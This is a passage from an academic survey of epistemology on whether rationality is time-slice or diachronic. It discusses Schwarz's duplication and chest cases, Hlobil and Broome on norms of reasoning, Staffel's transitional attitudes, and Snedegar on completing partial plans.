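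Podgorski also doubts that Uniqueness can explain what is wrong with Frank. If evidence depends on what a person believes or knows, Frank's evidence changes whenever his beliefs do. If it consists of present experience, there is too little of it at any moment to support most of what we believe. Hedden needs a kind of evidence that can support most of our beliefs but doesn't change whenever they do, and it isn't obvious what that could be.

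### Duplicates, chests and a biased coin

Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that people should sometimes keep a belief that their present evidence no longer supports. His principle is that people shouldn't revise an opinion in response to news they previously regarded as irrelevant to it. The time-slice view can conflict with this principle even when nobody forgets anything.

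In the thought experiment Vat, you build an exact duplicate of your brain in a vat and switch it on. It has the same experiences and apparent memories as you. If evidence depends only on how things seem, and doesn't favour either of two matching thinkers, you should now be 50% confident that you are the brain in the vat. Schwarz thinks you should stay confident that you aren't. You knew in advance that you would have a duplicate, and you never took this as a reason to doubt who you were.

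To show how following the evidence can lose you money, Schwarz imagines that you duplicate your whole body and its surroundings. On Monday, before the duplicate exists, you pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if you once went to school. On Saturday you think you may be the duplicate, who never went to school, so the ticket seems worth about 50 cents. You sell it for 60 cents, which guarantees a loss of 30 cents.

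You could also use duplicates to deceive yourself. Suppose you find a lump in your neck and fear it is cancer. You have 100 copies of yourself made, all with harmless lumps. If you are then equally likely to be any of the 101 people, you should be at least 99% confident that your lump is harmless. Schwarz, following Salow, calls this intentionally biased inquiry. It looks like the wishful thinking that attention to evidence should prevent.

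A time-slice theorist can reply to the bet as Hedden replies to other Dutch strategies, by saying that your earlier and later selves each made a reasonable trade. She can also ask whose accuracy counts. If you and the duplicate both stay 99% confident of being the original, your Brier penalty is 0.0001 and the duplicate's is 0.9801, an average of about 0.49. If you both move to 50%, each penalty is 0.25. So moving to 50% is more accurate on average for the people in this state of mind. Schwarz counts only the original, because the duplicate's beliefs didn't develop from yours. The two sides disagree about whether that history should matter.

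Another reply is that real memories are evidence and false ones aren't. You remember going to school and the duplicate only seems to, so your evidence shows that you are the original. Three Chests is Schwarz's answer to this reply. A treasure is equally likely to be in a red, a green or a blue chest. You look in the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you find the treasure, someone puts you overnight into the state you would have been in had the chest been empty. On Wednesday you therefore seem to remember two empty chests wherever the treasure is. If only real memories count, your credences should be:

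| Where the treasure is | What you really remember | Credence in Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Red chest | The green chest was empty | 1/2 |
| Green chest | The red chest was empty | 1/2 |
| Blue chest | Both were empty | Close to 1 |

Your credence in Blue starts at 1/3 and rises whatever happens. A bookie could sell you a $1 ticket against Blue for 67 cents on Sunday and buy it back for at most 50 cents on Wednesday. You could also arrange for someone to put the treasure in the blue chest if and only if your lump is harmless, and you would then become more confident that it is harmless, whatever happens.

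A time-slice theorist can avoid this by counting only how things seem to you as evidence. Since you would seem to remember two empty chests in every case, your credence in Blue should stay at 1/3. Schwarz recommends the same answer, arguing that you know your Wednesday beliefs can't reflect what you saw. But a theorist who answers Three Chests this way can no longer appeal to real memories in Vat, and has to defend moving to 50% in that case.

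In Fission Gamble, you and your friend Pedro fall asleep, and an experimenter tosses a coin with a 99% chance of heads. If it lands heads, you go into one of 100 identical rooms, and a machine turns Pedro into 99 copies, who fill the rest. If it lands tails, Pedro goes into one room and 99 copies of you fill the others. You wake up and can tell that you aren't Pedro or a copy of him. You have no false memories of past events and have lost no evidence. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

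You were 99% confident before you fell asleep, and nothing unexpected has happened. But only 1% of the people in the rooms would be non-Pedros after heads, compared with 99% after tails. If you might be anyone in the rooms, your evidence supports

c(heads | I am not a Pedro) = (0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.5.

Schwarz thinks you should keep your credence of 0.99. If you follow your evidence, you can predict before you fall asleep that you will lose confidence in something you have excellent reason to believe. He admits that the betting argument is less clear here, because it isn't obvious how to add up the winnings of 99 copies.

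A time-slice theorist can accept 0.5. In 100 runs of the experiment, with 99 heads and one tails, the heads runs produce 99 people who wake with your memories and the tails run produces another 99, so half the people in your position are in a tails run. This resembles the argument for 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty, and anyone who counts awakenings there has some reason to count people here. Another option is to give the one unduplicated person half the initial probability and share the other half among the 99 copies. You are then as likely to find that you aren't a Pedro after heads as after tails, and your credence stays at 0.99. Schwarz mentions this option but sees nothing that could motivate it.

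A theorist might also argue that nobody survives being copied, so if you wake up, the coin must have landed heads. Schwarz replies that what we should believe about a coin can't depend on the metaphysics of survival. Hedden should agree, having used the same idea to argue against conditionalisation.

### Advice and development

Schwarz also responds to Christensen's question about why your own past opinion should outrank a peer's. The question assumes that you survey several sets of credences and choose which to update. Schwarz thinks this misreads conditionalisation, which describes how a state of belief should develop as information comes in. Your earlier credences matter because they are the state that develops, and you needn't be able to look them up. This explains why the rule starts from your own credences, but it doesn't show that you should keep them once you learn what your peers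 think.

Schwarz finds it strange to suppose that any coherent state may follow any other. If a creature were made by joining one-second segments from the lives of many rational people in random order, each segment would be rational, but we wouldn't recognise the whole as a thinker at all. Hedden accepts something close to the view that Schwarz finds strange. If a demon kept changing your experiences and erasing your memories, Hedden thinks you should hold very different beliefs from one moment to the next, which would be unfortunate but not irrational.

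In Schwarz's example, you watch someone put two apples into an empty box and then take one out. You should believe that one apple is left, which seems to depend on keeping the information that there were two. A time-slice theorist can say that you remember the two apples, and that this memory is part of your present evidence. The two sides disagree only if you have forgotten. Schwarz thinks an ideally rational person wouldn't have forgotten, though he allows that people with limited memories may do well to forget some things. Williamson thinks forgetting is not a failure of rationality. Once the memory is gone, though, under both Carr's fallback norm and Hedden's rule you should do the best you can with the information you still have. This compromise isn't available in Vat and Fission Gamble, because nothing prevents you from keeping your old credence.

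## Reasoning as a movement between attitudes

People also change their minds without new evidence, by reasoning from what they already believe. In Hlobil's example from the start, two people have the same beliefs before and after they conclude that the storm missed Mobile. The careful thinker reaches this conclusion by modus tollens, and the careless one by affirming the consequent. Hlobil infers that the careless thinker broke a norm governing the inference itself, since the two differ in nothing else.

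This conclusion is compatible with Hedden's Synchronicity thesis, which concerns the attitudes a person ought to have at a given time. Hlobil claims only that there are also norms for how she should move from one set of attitudes to the next. Wedgwood, in *Epistemic Teleology*, similarly distinguishes assessing a state, such as a belief, from assessing an event, such as the judgement in which someone forms it.

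Hlobil suspects that philosophers miss these norms because they usually work with credences. A thinker who obeys the probability rules is already certain of every logical truth, so she has no deductions left to make.

### Is the fault in the step?

Hlobil adds a third person to answer the objection that the careless thinker's belief still rests on a bad argument. A demon gives this victim the careless thinker's beliefs, resting on the same bad grounds, without any reasoning taking place. Both hold a badly supported belief, but only the careless thinker has committed a fallacy. This answer works if committing a fallacy is a further failing, beyond having the belief it produces. Someone who doubts that can say the victim and the careless thinker are equally irrational.

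Another objection is that the fault lies in the careless thinker's disposition to reason badly, which she had from the beginning. But the careful thinker could have the same disposition and happen not to act on it this time. She would still do better than the careless thinker, so the difference lies in acting on the disposition, which happens over time.

Hedden replies that reasoning is only an aid for limited minds. An ideal creature would have the right beliefs without needing to infer anything, so a theory of what rationality requires of every possible thinker can leave reasoning out. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden (2016) softens this a little by allowing that there may be requirements on reasoning, as long as they derive from the requirements on a person's mental states. A pattern of reasoning is then rational only to the extent that it tends to help her satisfy those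 requirements.

Hlobil has several answers. Suppose an implant stopped you from reasoning but gave you beliefs that met every synchronic norm as reliably as possible. Hlobil thinks you would still lose the epistemic good of reasoning correctly. In another of his cases, whenever "if A then B" is true, "if B then A" happens to be true as well. Affirming the consequent would then be perfectly reliable but still a fallacy. Hedden could agree that it would be a fallacy in the logician's sense but deny that people in such a world would be irrational to use it.

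A better answer is that norms on reasoning sometimes seem more basic than norms on belief. The forecaster might suppose that the storm hit Mobile, work out that the airport would then have lost power, and conclude that if the storm hit Mobile, the airport lost power. She seems justified in believing this conditional because she reasoned well. Her evidence did support the conditional before she thought about it, as a defender of Hedden can point out, but that doesn't explain what makes her own belief a good one, since she could have reached the same conclusion by guessing.

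Both sides now agree that we can criticise people for how they reason, but they disagree about whether such criticism always depends on norms for mental states.

### Requirements, permissions and processes

Suppose the forecaster believes that the storm hit Panama City, and that if it did, the port there is closed. She cares whether the port is closed but hasn't yet concluded that it is. In Broome's view, rationality requires that if she has these two beliefs and cares about the answer, she also believes that the port is closed.

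She can meet this requirement by accepting the conclusion or by giving up either of the other beliefs, and the requirement doesn't favour any of these options. This seems right, because she may have excellent evidence that the storm turned west but not have taken it in. It would be odd if rationality then required her to believe that the port is closed just because she hasn't dropped a belief she ought to drop.

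Rationality permits the inference itself but does not require it, so she may leave it for later. Each requirement seems to have a matching permission, but in *Synchronic requirements and diachronic permissions* Broome sees no systematic relation between the two. This leaves him with a puzzle about why someone who takes only permitted steps should end up satisfying the requirements.

Niko Kolodny defended a different view in 2005, on which the requirements of rationality govern mental processes. To guide someone who has gone wrong, a requirement must pick out a particular change for her to make, and telling her to get into one of these three acceptable states doesn't do that. On a view of this kind, rationality requires the forecaster who holds both premises to believe that the port is closed.

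The drawback is a problem known as bootstrapping. Suppose she got both premises from a fortune-teller and has no reason to believe either. If she always has a reason to do what rationality requires, she now has a reason to believe that the port is closed, merely because she believes the premises. Kolodny concluded that there is no reason to be rational as such. Broome can avoid this conclusion because his requirement never singles out one belief, but he then needs another source of guidance. The obvious source is her evidence, which may support one of the three changes over the others.

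### Which requirements can reasoning satisfy?

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, turn Broome's puzzle into a mathematical question. They represent a person by the set C of all her attitudes, including beliefs, preferences and intentions. A reasoning rule consists of a set P of premise attitudes and a conclusion attitude c. If she has every attitude in P, applying the rule changes C to C ∪ {c}; otherwise, C stays the same.

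Following Broome, they take reasoning to be a conscious process that works on the contents of a person's attitudes. Rules can therefore only add attitudes, never remove them, and they can't start from the absence of an attitude. She keeps applying her rules until they add nothing new. Whether she can become rational in this way depends on the type of requirement:

| Type | What it requires | Example | Can reasoning satisfy it? |
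|---|---|---|---|
| Closedness | If she has certain attitudes, she has a further one | Modus ponens | Yes |
| Consistency | She doesn't have certain attitudes together | Not believing both X and "not X" | No |
| Completeness | She has at least one of certain attitudes | Preferring one of two options, or being indifferent | Usually only by risking inconsistency |

To achieve closedness, she can adopt a matching rule for each requirement. These rules never make a consistent person inconsistent, because consistent attitudes form part of some fully rational set, and that set already contains everything the rules could add.

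The proof for consistency is that if she starts with the forbidden combination, she will still have it after reasoning, because reasoning doesn't remove any attitudes.

For completeness, suppose some rules always led people to compare travelling by train with travelling by car. The rules would have to produce a preference or an indifference even in someone who started with no attitudes at all. But rules respond only to attitudes that people have, so they would produce the same result in everyone else too. If that result was a preference for the train, then someone who already preferred the car to the bus and the bus to the train would end up with circular preferences. The same argument rules out any completeness requirement if each attitude that would satisfy it conflicts with some consistent set of attitudes.

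The result about consistency matters most here because it covers the case that the AGM theory was designed for. The forecaster believes her two premises and then learns that the port is open. By modus ponens she can add "the port is closed", and by modus tollens she can add "the storm missed Panama City". Neither step removes a belief, so taking both leaves her with contradictory beliefs about the port and the storm. AGM describes the beliefs she should end up with, but she can't reach them by reasoning in Broome's sense.

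She could conclude that she ought to stop believing that the storm hit Panama City, but this would add a new belief without removing the old one. Broome thinks that automatic processes normally prevent people from having contradictory beliefs. Dietrich and colleagues add that reasoning can help these processes, for example by undermining the grounds for a belief, which may then fade. They conclude that becoming rational depends partly on processes outside our conscious control.

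One might object that people do reason their way out of beliefs, as someone seems to do when they say "the port is open, so the storm can't have hit". Dietrich and colleagues accept that the difficulty disappears if reasoning can begin or end with the absence of an attitude. So their negative results depend partly on Broome's narrow use of the word "reasoning".

The positive result doesn't fully solve Broome's puzzle either. It shows that a reasoner would satisfy every closedness requirement if she applied all her rules to the end, but being permitted to take each step doesn't oblige her to continue. The result also doesn't help her choose between accepting a conclusion and dropping a premise, since the model allows only the first.

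Dietrich, Staras and Sugden's later paper *Abstract rationality* (2022) extends these notions from single requirements to a person's attitudes as a whole. Her attitudes are consistent if she could become rational without losing any, and complete if she could become rational without gaining any. Someone who intends to evacuate and believes that this means leaving tonight, but doesn't intend to leave tonight, may be irrational but consistent, because she only needs to add an intention.

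### A half-finished calculation

Reasoning takes time, so there is always a lag between gaining a reason and fully responding to it, as Podgorski (2017) points out in *Rational Delay*. The usual synchronic norms don't allow for this lag, and he argues that the most natural diachronic replacements don't either. We therefore need to ask what someone should think while she is still reasoning.

Suppose a woman wants to know whether 391 is a prime number. She only has to try dividing it by the primes up to 19, because 20 × 20 is already more than 391. Before trying a prime p, she gives it a 1 in p chance of dividing the number, and she treats these chances as independent. Her confidence should then change like this:

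| Stage | Confidence that 391 is prime |
|---|---|
| Before trying anything | 17% |
| After finding that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it | 64% |
| After finding that 7, 11 and 13 don't either | 89% |
| After finding that 17 does | 0% |

The 89%, for example, is 16/17 × 18/19, the chance that neither of the two remaining primes divides the number.

The probability rules require a credence of 0 throughout, because it is a truth of arithmetic that 391 is 17 × 23. Although she does everything right, her credence moves steadily further from 0 until the last step, and her Brier penalty on this proposition rises from 0.03 to about 0.8. Someone who stopped after trying 13 and decided that 391 wasn't prime because it looked unlucky would be more accurate but hardly more rational.

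Julia Staffel develops a theory of such cases in her book *Unfinished business* (2025). A terminal attitude is the conclusion of a person's reasoning about a question. A transitional attitude is one she has towards a possible answer at the start of that reasoning or during it. Terminal attitudes are usually stable, and people assert them, act on them and use them as premises. Transitional attitudes can change from minute to minute, and people normally rely on them only if something stops them from finishing their reasoning. *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes* argues that credences and suspended judgements can be either transitional or terminal, but that belief is suitable only as a terminal attitude.

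On this theory, the ordinary standards of justification apply to terminal attitudes. For transitional ones, Staffel, in *Suspension in Inquiry*, proposes a standard called pro tem rationality, which has two conditions:

- The person is using a permissible method to settle the question. Studying horoscopes to find a murderer, for instance, doesn't qualify.
- Her attitude fits the evidence she has considered so far and the way she has considered it.

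The woman's 89% meets both conditions, but it would be a poor conclusion.

These conditions refer to what she has done up to now, but they need not conflict with the time-slice view. If she remembers which primes she has tried, her progress is part of her present state.

### Does thinking produce evidence?

Staffel's main example is a detective, Fletcher, who goes home for the night with a murder unsolved and DNA test results due in the morning. Her evidence already points to the gardener, and she would see this if she thought about it for another couple of hours. It seems reasonable for her to be undecided tonight, but on standard views her total evidence supports high confidence that the gardener did it. The pending test can't explain why her indecision is reasonable, because she could reasonably be undecided at this stage even if no test were coming.

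Staffel's explanation is that Fletcher is justified because she hasn't drawn a conclusion. It isn't enough that she doesn't yet appreciate what her evidence shows. Another detective, Tupper, doesn't appreciate his evidence either, because he jumps to a conclusion and overlooks a fact he knows that undermines it. We don't think this justifies his belief.

A rival view needs only one standard because it treats deliberation as a source of new evidence. On this view, Fletcher's evidence doesn't support the gardener's guilt until Fletcher has thought it through. Similarly, the woman dividing 391 gains evidence each time she finds that a prime doesn't divide it.

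Staffel objects that this leads to a regress. Suppose that a justified belief must fit a person's total evidence, that she must also see how her evidence supports it, and that whatever she sees becomes further evidence. When Fletcher sees that her evidence E supports the gardener's guilt, her total evidence becomes E plus this insight. She must now see that this larger body of evidence supports his guilt, which adds another insight to her evidence, and so on without end.

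At least one of these claims must be rejected, and Staffel thinks rejecting any of them is bad for the rival view. If justification doesn't depend on total evidence, or doesn't require insight, then Fletcher's growing insight can't explain why different attitudes are justified at different times. If insights aren't evidence, the rival view's central claim is false.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson holds a more modest position that avoids the regress. People can draw obvious inferences immediately, but for less obvious ones they may first need to establish intermediate results, which count as additional evidence. His position fits the calculation well, because "13 does not divide 391" is such a result. The probability rules would still need relaxing, as they did for Einstein's calculation. Staffel replies that Fletcher may not need an intermediate result. Perhaps she only has to think of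 two facts at once for the answer to be obvious.

If so, Weatherson's position doesn't cover every case, and having two standards looks worth the extra complication. But a great deal then depends on whether someone has finished thinking. Tupper could avoid criticism by calling his hasty belief provisional, so we would have to judge from how he uses it. If he arrests someone before anything forces him to act, he is treating the belief as a conclusion.

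### Filling in a plan

Intentions raise a similar question, because people often adopt a plan before working out the details. On Monday the forecaster decides to visit her friend in Pensacola on Friday, without deciding how to get there. That is sensible on Monday, but if she still hasn't decided by Friday morning, something has gone wrong.

Snedegar (2017), in *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans*, argues against Hedden that a theory of rationality needs at least one diachronic norm for reasoning, one requiring people to fill in the details of their partial plans. This goes beyond Broome's permissions. Although she may put off drawing a conclusion about the port for as long as she likes, she must choose how to travel before the time for travelling has passed.

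Snedegar also explores a synchronic approach. A simple version would require her to decide at any moment when she intends to go and believes that she won't get there unless she decides then. On Monday she doesn't believe that she has to decide right away, so she can wait. By Friday morning she does believe it, and if she still hasn't decided, her attitudes at that moment are incoherent.

This version works well when there is a clear deadline, such as the last time for booking a ticket, but is less convincing when there isn't one. At each moment on Friday, she may correctly think that another minute's delay will make no difference. She never believes that she has to decide now, and she is still at home in the evening. It is natural to locate her mistake in the day as a whole, as Podgorski does with the order "Don't move!". A time-slice theorist might reply that by the afternoon she had good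 evidence that she would keep putting it off, and should therefore have decided. This seems right if she noticed what she was doing, but otherwise the reply needs a further claim about what she ought to have noticed.

Even when the forecaster does sit down to decide, reasoning may not be enough. If the train and the car are equally good, she is in the position of Buridan's ass, which starves between two identical bales of hay because it can't choose. Broome thinks the ass could reason its way to either bale, since reasoning leaves room for choice. Dietrich and colleagues reply that if the ass has a rule leading to each intention, nothing in its reasoning prevents it from forming both, and reasoning can't then remove one. The rule "take the train unless you already intend to drive" would solve the problem, but Broome's account doesn't allow reasoning to start from the absence of an intention.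 If they are right, a norm to fill in plans requires something that explicit reasoning can't always safely provide, and the forecaster may have to pick without it.
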